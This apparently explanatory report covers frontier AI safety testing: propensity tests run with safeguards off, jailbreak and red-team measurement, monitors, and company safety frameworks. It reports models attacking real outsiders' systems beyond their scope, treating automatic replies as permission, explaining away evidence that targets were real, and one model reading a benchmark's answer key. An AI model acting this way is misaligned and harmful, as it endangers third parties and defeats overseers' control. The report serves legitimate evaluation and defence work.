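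Developers have studied propensities in this kind of configuration before. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, on the other's released models with some external safeguards disabled. The tests therefore examined the tendencies of models that customers were using.

The same reasoning doesn't work for a helpful-only model. Its extra training can cause emergent misalignment, so an attack on outsiders might come from that training rather than from anything in the release model. If a helpful-only agent goes out of bounds, testers should repeat the task with the release model in a closed simulation before drawing conclusions about that model. Good behaviour by a helpful-only agent doesn't show that the release model is safe either, because the extra training may also have improved behaviour.

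Even with identical weights, the rate of misconduct may differ between configurations. An agent's behaviour depends on its task, its tools and what has already happened in the run. A classifier can also change what happens next, because a blocked agent may give up or look for another route. The AISI incident is therefore good evidence that Mythos 5 can act against outsiders without instructions to do so, but poor evidence of how often Fable 5 would do anything similar.

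### Impossible tasks and apparent simulations

The faulty prompts in AISI's test are a serious confound, because an agent that can't finish its task within the rules has an unusual reason to break them. One way to address this is to give several models the same impossible task. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

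All three models faced the same task, so its impossibility can't explain why their rates differed. However, it may well have raised all three rates, so they aren't forecasts for tasks that have a proper solution.

Anthropic also replayed AISI's incident from a point partway through. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 launched the attack on the open-source project in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. A gap this large suggests that Mythos 5 is more prone to such attacks than the other models. But the replays started after the agent had failed by other means, so the chance that a fresh run would end in such an attack is far lower than 83%.

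The other confound is that the agents may have thought everything was a simulation. They were in a hacking exercise with fictional companies, and in Anthropic's cases they were told in the prompt that they had no internet access. If an agent sincerely believes a real person is a fictional character, its attack is evidence of bad judgement about its surroundings rather than a willingness to hurt people. In August, AISI couldn't tell how far this explained its own incident.

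Later experiments make the innocent explanation hard to accept for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the tool outputs from the package incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly recognised the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise evidence of a real system, but it rarely did so when that would have interfered with its plan.

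Anthropic next edited the transcript to see what would change the model's behaviour. It restarted the model just before it committed to publishing the package, and added technical clues that the system was real. The share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of out-of-bounds actions stayed at about 45%. Stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of those continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

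AISI ran a similar experiment on its own incident and published the results on 23 October. During long tasks, a summary of the agent's earlier work periodically replaces the full record. AISI edited this summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the rate of attacks did not fall. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. When it misdescribed the target, it always described a real person as simulated, which AISI calls motivated reasoning.

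Anthropic's flat statement stopped the original attack and AISI's didn't, perhaps because the incidents, wording and starting points differed. Both experiments restarted the model partway through a long run, and Anthropic cautions that a model may misbehave in a replay partly because the transcript already contains misbehaviour. The experiments are therefore better evidence about why Mythos 5 continued misbehaving than about how often it would start.

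Together, they still undermine the defence that the model thought it was in a game. If an agent's stated belief shifts to suit what it is already doing, testers can't use that belief to excuse the action.

It is also hard to judge whether newer models are safer when the test environment looks simulated. In Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might be more careful with real targets, or as ready as Mythos 5 to explain away the evidence. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models' lower rates of harmful actions are due to better training or awareness of being evaluated.

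When Anthropic added more alignment exercises to a model's reinforcement learning, biased reasoning fell on a test kept separate from training. This is some evidence that better training produced a real improvement, but the test was also artificial, so the result can't settle the disagreement.

### AISI's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

In its next test, AISI gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra a hacking task, again with the cyber classifiers off. The environment simulated the outside internet, so agents could misbehave without any risk to real developers. Each agent also received a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. This made the situation similar to the one in which Mythos 5 had gone wrong.

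AISI counted how often each model completed a supply-chain attack, which means getting malicious code into software that other people rely on, against targets outside the scope of the test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results, which AISI published on 28 September:

| Model | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack |
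|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, pre-release | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | None |

These figures depend on skill as well as propensity, because a less capable model might attempt an attack and fail. Some of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% may therefore be due to Astra's greater hacking skill. But AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general more often than the older models, so greater skill at finishing an attack probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

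AISI's result is in tension with OpenAI's own assessment. Astra's system card describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, based partly on a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The two findings could both be correct, because ordinary programming rarely gives an agent a reason to attack a stranger's software, whereas AISI's agents started from a record of failure on a hacking task. OpenAI's result is more relevant to a company that wants help with its code, but anyone planning a hacking test should prepare for the behaviour AISI found.

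Clearer instructions reduced the problem but didn't remove it. After AISI rewrote the prompt to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on the simulated internet. MindStudio, a software vendor, gives second-hand figures for what appears to be a related test. Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs with the original wording and in 2 of 500 with stricter wording. If those figures are right, a better prompt prevents most of the misconduct, but about 40 in every 10,000 runs would still go out of bounds.

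Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither older model did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, including when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A human supervisor would presumably have refused, so part of the 29.2% may be due to having no human to answer these requests. This could also happen in a company that leaves agents running overnight with a standard reply to their questions.

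AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of the test, because Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that nothing was real. It concludes only that the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation, and notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attempts. Given the experiments on Mythos 5, it would be unwise to assume that an agent will behave well just because its targets are real.

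### What testers now have to justify

Before July 2026, an evaluator could switch off the classifiers and leave internet access on with little explanation. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access, and Anthropic requires outside partners to meet set conditions before they run its pre-release models without cyber safeguards.

Shared standards are taking longer. On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review its approach to third-party testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, and what isolation, monitoring and stop conditions it expects. Irregular announced a white paper on running such tests securely. Neither OpenAI's review nor Irregular's white paper appears to have been published. AISI planned an independent review by METR and was still settling its scope in August. AISI's list of publications up to 26 October includes its own investigation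 of the incident and a post on technical best practice, but no METR review. METR has separately agreed with Anthropic to investigate that company's four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

In the meantime, the incident reports themselves give testers a good idea of what to settle before they remove any safeguards.

#### Network access

Before testers connect a test to the internet, they should have to show that they can't run it offline. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate them. That is fair for some scenarios, but AISI's later work suggests that testers can learn a lot without a connection. AISI ran its Zero Energy range, which simulates a well-defended company network, with the internet off. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, as Mathur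 reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

Even in that test, the models had more access than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a faulty router setting let them reach protected services without first breaking into the machines in front of them. The mistake made the result harder to interpret but endangered no one, because the range had no connection to the outside world, whereas Irregular's configuration error exposed a real company. Testers will keep making such mistakes, so the safest environment is one where no single wrong setting can open a route to the internet.

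Partly blocking internet access can leave more reachable than testers realize. ComplexDiscovery describes a test of a Kimi model in which the firm Frontier Security blocked most of the web but allowed connections for maintaining software packages. The code-hosting site GitHub was still reachable, and the model used it to download the benchmark and read the answer key. Before each run, testers should try to reach outside addresses from inside the environment. They should also recheck any fictional company names against real domains, as Irregular now recommends, because people register new domains all the time.

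#### Live monitoring

AISI discovered its incident through general security monitoring, up to three days after the first unsanctioned action. A monitor for a hacking test has to catch such actions faster, and it has to distinguish them from the hacking the agent is supposed to do. Irregular found that existing monitoring tools flag most of an agent's legitimate work as an attack.

The rarity of real incidents makes this worse. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 goes out of bounds and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others. Reviewers would get about 100 false alarms for every real incident, and might soon stop reading the alerts carefully. A monitor should do better if it checks where an action is directed rather than how malicious it looks, because attacks on machines inside the range are part of the test, while a connection to an unknown address outside it needs attention even if it seems harmless.

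Testers also shouldn't rely on a monitor that takes the agent's explanation at face value. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 package incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour.

#### Stop conditions

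A rule in the prompt helps but isn't enough to stop an agent. In its replays, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since then. In a run of several hundred turns, an instruction given at the start may have little effect by the end.

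The environment therefore has to enforce the limit, for example by automatically suspending a run when the agent contacts an unapproved system. If several agents share a task, one alarm should pause them all, since AISI's agents reused what others had left behind. Requests for permission should go to a person and be denied automatically if nobody is available.

An agent also needs a way to give up. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after finding that it couldn't abort its task. A command that ends the run and records the reason would take almost no work to add, and testers could then see which tasks a model abandoned as impossible or improper.

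#### Solvable tasks

Before testing a model, someone should complete the task by the intended route, using the same prompt, tools and network settings that the agent will have. If the task can't be completed that way, the capability score can be misleading, and the agent could harm the public by looking for a solution out of bounds. Testers should repeat the check whenever they change the environment, because the change may have made the task unsolvable.

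Impossible tasks are still useful for testing propensity. Anthropic has added a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release testing because its earlier audits had not predicted what Mythos 5 would do. Testers who want to know how an agent behaves when every permitted route fails should use a task like this deliberately, and only in an environment where every target it could attack is simulated.

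## Testing the safeguards of the production configuration

To test the safeguards that customers will encounter, the developer freezes the system it plans to ship, decides what will count as a breach, and has skilled testers attack the whole system. The developer then switches off one layer of safeguards at a time to find out which layers stopped the attacks.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, makes this testing part of a wider process. Developers state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards they plan to use, and gather evidence about them, partly from outsiders. They also plan regular retests, then decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

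### Fixing the system and defining a breach

A single setting can change the result a lot. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) attacked 15 leading closed models for Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. Cisco reports that switching on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, with everything else unchanged, cut the success rate of multi-message attacks from 88% to 43%. A buyer who read only the lower figure and then ran the model without reasoning would face about twice the attack success rate they expected.

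Testers should record the model snapshot, system prompt, tools, settings and account type, along with the version of each classifier and the score at which it blocks. They should also record which model wrote each answer. In the Fable 5 app, for example, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, so a harmful answer may come from the older model.

AISI suggests that testers start from the company's own rules when defining a breach of the safeguards. For example, if the rules forbid users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model, testers can write a requirement that the safeguards must prevent this, along with a description of the attackers and any assumptions. Taken literally, even the slightest help with a cyberattack would violate that requirement, so testers also need to specify how much help counts as a breach.

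OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour prohibits responses that would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). The policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work but not targeted, step-by-step guidance. A test plan could turn this distinction into a short scale, from general background to a complete and specific answer, and mark the point where a serious breach begins.

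Testers should also plan for partial success by counting any harmful help the attacker received before the block. Fable 5's hacking classifiers, for example, took 27 turns on average to flag a run.

### Attacking the whole system

Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that researchers should prioritise the safety of systems over the robustness of models. They wrote the paper at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. They use "system" to mean an application together with its monitoring, staff, users and surroundings. A safe model can become dangerous when someone connects it to a payment service or lets it run code. A system also has defences that a model lacks, because a developer can detect a malicious user and close the account.

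Whole systems are harder to measure than models alone. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a model to a system to several agents adds many more sources of variance. That is a good reason to repeat each attack several times and test the layers separately afterwards, but not to test only the model, because even a precise result for the model alone doesn't measure the product.

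The people who built the safeguards should not be the ones who attack them in testing, since they may overlook the same weaknesses they missed when building them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, recommends using a separate internal team or outside partners. It also recommends giving these testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser blocking thresholds, because a real attacker might put in far more effort than they can. Loosening the thresholds changes the system being tested, so testers should report those results separately.

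Wang and colleagues at Scale AI point out that an attack that needs unlimited, undisguised requests isn't realistic, because the developer would ban the user. But banning testers would end the exercise before they had learned much. The practical solution is to exempt them from bans and log when each ban would have happened. A jailbreak that took 30 hours and would have gotten six of the attacker's accounts banned is less worrying than one that took 30 hours on a single account.

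*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by AISI and outside collaborators, handles bans in a similar way. Its hypothetical developer first measures how quickly each tester gets harmful requests answered, then adjusts the results for bans, which it assesses separately.

### Testing layer by layer

After attacking the whole system, testers should switch off its layers one at a time. Suppose that they run the same 1,000 attacks against four configurations:

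| Configuration | Attacks that get harmful help |
|---|---|
| No refusal training, classifiers off | 950 |
| Refusal training only | 300 |
| Classifiers only | 40 |
| Refusal training and classifiers | 35 |

The classifiers provide most of the protection. Refusal training alone cuts the number of successful attacks from 950 to 300, but with the classifiers on, it only cuts the number from 40 to 35. If the two layers failed independently, refusal training would stop about two-thirds of those 40 attacks and leave about 13. Instead, most of the attacks that beat the classifiers also beat refusal training. The Scale AI paper makes the general point that there may be no benefit in having two safeguards that catch and miss the same things.

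Replaying a fixed set of attacks on each configuration makes the results easier to compare, but it can make a weak layer look stronger than it is. Attackers designed those inputs to beat the full system, and might find much easier ones if they knew that a layer was missing. Testers should therefore also develop new attacks against each reduced configuration.

According to OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5, AISI found several jailbreaks that got past the model's own refusals without making its answers worse, but OpenAI's monitor then flagged the output. One jailbreak got past every layer, though OpenAI said that anyone developing it in practice would have triggered many flags and eventually lost their account. Testing only the refusals would have made the product look much weaker than it was. Testers also couldn't have seen how much the product depended on the monitor if they had tested only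 the complete system.

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes how to test components separately and combine the results, because testing everything at once is often impractical. Combining separate results can underestimate how many attacks succeed. In the hypothetical example above, someone who multiplied the two layers' separate failure rates would expect 13 successful attacks instead of 35.

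Some layers detect misuse without blocking it, so they need another kind of test. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, including 94% of the high-priority ones. It also flagged 1% of the conversations that the classifier did not rate potentially harmful.

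The stronger classifier is an imperfect reference, because the 78% leaves out any misuse that both methods missed. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the method would flag about 13 harmless conversations for every harmful one. That many false alarms would be acceptable for choosing which conversations to examine more closely, but not for banning people automatically.

A monitor's score also depends on the attack policy, which governs how the simulated attacker behaves. In a November 2026 case study, the AI Security Institute found that the choice of attack policy can make monitor evaluations misleading. A monitor that catches careless attackers may do much worse against one that waits for a good opportunity.

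### Four measures

No single number describes how strong a set of safeguards is. The most useful measures are these:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Successful attacks as a share of all attempts | One reliable jailbreak among thousands of failures |
| Expert hours to a serious breach | Each tester's time until the first serious breach | How little time the next attacker needs if someone shares the jailbreak |
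| Universality | Share of a fixed set of harmful requests that one jailbreak unlocks | Poor or incorrect answers |
| Wrongful blocking | Share of harmless requests that the system refuses or blocks | Which users lose the most |

A model can have a low attack success rate and still be vulnerable, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Raconteur reports that in AISI's testing of 22 anonymised models, 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. The success rate was only about 3.4%, but every model was vulnerable.

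For dangers such as biological weapons, whether a jailbreak is universal matters more than whether it works once. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), AISI's Xander Davies describes universal jailbreaks as ones that let a user carry out a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model. If an attacker needs a new jailbreak for every question, a project with 50 questions becomes very slow, and each attempt gives the developer another chance to notice.

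When safeguards are measured by how many hours testers take to breach them, the results should include testers who fail. Suppose five testers have 40 hours each, and three achieve a serious breach after 6, 11 and 30 hours. The other two should be recorded as "more than 40", which makes the median 30 hours. Leaving them out would lower the median to 11 and make the safeguards look weaker. But attackers can publish what they find, so the 6-hour result may be the best guide to how long the safeguards would hold against a community of attackers.

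The example safety case uses a separate curve for each tester, showing how many harmful requests were fulfilled as the tester spent more time. If one tester gets a single answer after 6 hours and nothing more, and another gets every answer at that point, their times to a first breach are the same but their curves differ.

Testers must also measure how often a system wrongly blocks harmless requests, because a system that refused every request would score perfectly on the other three measures. In *RefusalBench*, a test built on biology research prompts, nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but the share of harmless prompts they refused ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6.

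Some published scores combine the two kinds of error. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that averages refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals. The company tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models itself without any classifiers. This matches what an attacker could get in each case, but it also means that a difference in score between a closed and an open model may come from the filters rather than the models. The combined score is convenient for ranking, but someone planning a release needs the two rates separately.

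### Why a refusal rate is weak evidence

Many safety tests send a model a list of plainly harmful requests, one message at a time, and count the refusals. These tests are easy to run and catch gross failures, such as those of a model with almost no refusal training. They measure resistance to attack poorly, because someone who wants harmful help is unlikely to ask for it plainly and then give up when refused.

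Wording alone can determine whether a model refuses a request. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model refused a request that sounded malicious, then fully answered a more neutral request for the same information. A benchmark that contained only the malicious-sounding version would have counted the refusal as a success.

Attack success also depends on the number of messages. Across the 15 models in the Cisco study, CFO Dive reports, single-message attacks succeeded 2% to 65% of the time, while attacks that adapted over several messages succeeded 8% to 88% of the time. The models also ranked differently on the two kinds of attack, so a buyer can't estimate a model's multi-message score by adding a fixed amount to its published single-message score.

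Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) makes a broader case against relying on such tests. It defines a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model did the right thing with a given input, which covers more than resistance to attack and means that a refusal can be a failure. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) gives the company's example of a model that declines every question about suicide, which would get an excellent refusal rate while giving no support to people in crisis.

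Anthropic also argues that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* recounts an example from Anthropic's paper, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a partner. Each question seems harmless, so the plan is clear only from the whole conversation. Anthropic therefore has a second model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

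Counting a conversation as failed if any reply in it is bad is sensible, but it makes scores depend heavily on the conversation's length. A model with an independent 1% chance of a bad reply at each turn would fail about 18% of 20-turn conversations. Testers should publish the number of turns with the score, and shouldn't compare the score with a failure rate per message.

Automated graders can also miscount refusals. According to Kumari, Anthropic warns that an AI judge may rate a response as safe because it includes a warning, even when harmful content follows. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot study, 15% of all responses combined a warning with harmful content. A team that uses an automated judge should have experts grade a sample of the same responses, including many that the judge rated as safe.

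### Comparing jailbroken answers with helpful-only answers

An input that gets past the safeguards may also make the model's answer vague or wrong, and so of little use to an attacker. Testers who count every answer as a breach will then overstate the danger.

Testers can use a helpful-only model to measure how much information a jailbreak recovers. They ask it, without a jailbreak, the same questions they asked the jailbroken product, and experts use its answers to draw up a list of important points. A grader then scores both sets of answers against the list without knowing which model produced them. If the helpful-only model's answers include 18 of 20 points and the jailbroken product's include 6, the attacker has recovered a third of what the safeguards were protecting.

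Anthropic used a comparison of this kind in 2024 to test constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's to most of the target questions. Anthropic estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find one, and none of them succeeded.

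How much a jailbreak lowers the quality of a model's answers varies widely. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić and colleagues measured the loss by training models to refuse harmless subjects such as maths, jailbreaking them, and marking their answers. The jailbreaks got past the refusals on maths, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5's refusals caused no such loss. Testers therefore have to measure the loss for each jailbreak they find.

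The comparison depends on the quality of the helpful-only model. If that model comes from an early snapshot, the release model might give better answers than it does, even when jailbroken. The helpful-only answer may also be wrong, in which case a jailbroken answer that repeats the same mistakes would get full marks. Experts should check the helpful-only answers before anyone uses them as references for grading.

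A low score can also go out of date. An attacker who gets a third of an answer today has shown that the safeguards can fail, and may get the rest with more work. Testers should treat a poor jailbroken answer as a partial breach and let the person who found it keep trying.

### What a clean result means

If testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. Let p be the chance that any one attempt succeeds. The chance that all 300 fail is then (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

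(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore about 1%. For any large number of clean attempts, the bound is roughly 3 divided by that number, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean attempts.

Even if the true success rate were 1% per attempt, a patient attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 70 attempts. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true of attacks by people.

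Attempts by the same person tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose 10 testers each make 30 failed attempts, and each tester either has the skill to break in or doesn't. This gives 10 independent observations rather than 300, and the same formula gives an upper bound of about 26% on the share of such people who could succeed. Similarly, 300 slight variations of one prompt are not 300 independent observations.

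The bigger difficulty is that attackers learn. A jailbreak might take 400 failed attempts to develop and then work 90% of the time. A tester who stops after 300 attempts will see no successes and report a success rate below 1%. Better statistical analysis can't correct that estimate, because the first 300 attempts contain no information about what happens after the 400th.

Anthropic's classifiers had a similar history. After more than 3,000 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak, the company invited the public to attack a newer version in February 2025. Someone found a universal jailbreak within about a week. The newer version blocked fewer harmless requests than the original, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, the first result was a poor forecast of how the newer version would perform.

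The bound is still useful for automated tests that draw attacks at random from a fixed collection, where its assumptions roughly hold. When human attackers find nothing, it is more useful to report how much effort they made. For example, "Six specialists with full knowledge of the filters found no universal jailbreak in 60 hours each" gives readers some idea of who the safeguards might stop. Testers can also report how far the best attack got, because a team that was still making steady progress when time ran out was probably closer to a jailbreak than one that was stuck after an hour.

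### Published results

The best-protected models became much harder to jailbreak in 2025. Davies reports that the time AISI needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. This fits the roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations reported in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

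The improvement was uneven. Biological misuse took about 5 hours to unlock, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, presumably because developers had concentrated on biology. Davies also found that a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Developers therefore can't expect a more capable successor to be better protected unless they also work on its safeguards.

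OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports while testing the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. CAISI, also working with OpenAI, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites on a user's behalf. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other sites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

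The two institutes also tested successive versions of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic changed the design of the safeguards in response, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Across its biology work with both companies, the AI Security Institute found dozens of vulnerabilities. These exercises made the products safer, but the results apply to versions that the developers then changed, so a retest is needed to measure how strong the repaired products are.

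The 2026 results are less encouraging. In February, the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's testers got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. This time is not directly comparable with the 7 hours from 2025, because the subject, and perhaps the standard for success, was different. But it is hard to find evidence that the rapid gains of 2025 continued.

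Times like these also reflect how quickly a professional team can break safeguards, often with a developer's help. Most people would need much longer, but an automated attack could remove that advantage for the defender, since running it doesn't require the skill needed to write it.

### Limits of a safeguard test

Finding out how capable the model is behind its safeguards takes a capability evaluation, because a safeguard test can't show it. According to Google DeepMind's strategy paper, red teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but researchers still need better ways to relate that difficulty to overall risk.

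The test also shows little about what would happen if the model were stolen. AISI's principles explicitly exclude security measures against theft. A thief would face only the model's refusal training, and 60 hours of failed attacks on the complete product would not show how long it would take to defeat that training alone.

Test results don't reliably carry over to a changed system, even when the change is meant as an improvement. In the persuasion tests by Kowal and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to argue for harmful positions in 35% of cases, while its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did so in nearly all of them. A developer who reused the older model's result would have missed this increase.

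Developers should decide in advance which changes will trigger a new test. These should include a new model, classifier, blocking threshold or tool, a major change to the system prompt, and a new group of users with looser restrictions. For smaller updates, developers can replay every jailbreak that earlier testers found. The updated system needs to pass this replay, but passing is not very strong evidence that the safeguards work, because developers often train new classifiers on those same jailbreaks. The test should therefore include at least some new attacks.

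Safeguards can also weaken while the system stays the same, as attackers find and share new methods. AISI's example safety case deals with this through continuous testing or a bounty programme that pays people for reporting jailbreaks. If outsiders begin to find serious breaches in 5 hours where the pre-release testers needed 50, the developer should act on the new figure.

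## Combining the two sets of results

Developers usually first use the helpful-only model's score to decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, which determines what safeguards it needs. They then attack the production configuration to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. Finally, someone at the company has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, called the residual risk.

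The hypothetical model that solved 58 of 100 hacking tasks is above the threshold of 50, so its developer has to protect it against misuse. A good result in the safeguard test can justify releasing the model, but can't move it back below the threshold. OpenAI's older ratings could make this distinction unclear, because a "medium" rating after mitigations could describe either a weak model or a strong one behind good filters.

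### How the companies word the two steps

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) all follow this logic in different words.

| Company | Capability that calls for safeguards | What the safeguards must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A "High capability threshold", with a "Critical" one above it | Risks "sufficiently minimized" before deployment, and at Critical during development too |
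| Google DeepMind | A "Critical Capability Level", at which a model without mitigations may pose "heightened risk of severe harm" | Residual risk at "an acceptable level" |
| Anthropic, for known chemical and biological weapons | The ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | Protections at least as strong as its existing ones; for the whole industry, "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely |

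None of these phrases gives a number for the safeguard test. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the new version had stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A critic replied in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the directions for misuse safeguards were fine but that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The critic has a point, because two reviewers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether OpenAI had met its own standard. In practice, the company's Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, recommends the level and type of safeguards a model needs.

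OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of models at the Critical level, whether or not it plans to release them, so testing only the public product would come too late. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at that level for hacking. The company was revising the rules by then, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse and misalignment after release. A developer that works this way has to ask whether its safeguards are enough at every stage.

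Google DeepMind separates the two steps most clearly. In an "inherent risk assessment", it compares the model's abilities with the company's thresholds as if there were no mitigations. It also sets lower "alert thresholds", meant to warn it before a model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches no threshold, the company treats the risk as acceptable. Otherwise, it carries out a "residual risk assessment" of the safeguards, and at a critical level it also writes a safety case. According to Google DeepMind (2025), staff develop the safeguards and the safety case together, a governance body reviews the case, and general release follows only if that body approves. The review continues after release.

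Google DeepMind requires safeguards to reduce residual misuse risk only for external deployment. It therefore relies mainly on security controls, such as limits on who can access the weights, to guard against misuse by staff. The company also admits that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

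Anthropic has changed its approach the most. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate measures in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do itself from what it recommends for the industry. It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

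For models at the threshold for known weapons, called CB-1 in its system cards, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its initial constitutional classifiers, along with access controls, red teaming and bug bounties. It also expects to meet its recommendation for the industry, but doesn't guarantee it. Testers can check the promise about robustness by attacking the old and new classifiers in the same way. If the new ones held up at least as well, that would show protection hadn't weakened, but a filter that was adequate for last year's model may be inadequate for a more capable one.

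Anthropic's policy lists four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. None is specifically for hacking, so a high hacking score doesn't by itself trigger any of them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have hacking thresholds. Anthropic still put hacking filters on Fable 5, but for reasons outside that list.

#### Comparisons with other companies' models

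Google DeepMind also considers what other companies have released. If a rival's model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, Google DeepMind reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but several companies could each reason this way about the others, and none would have to improve its safeguards.

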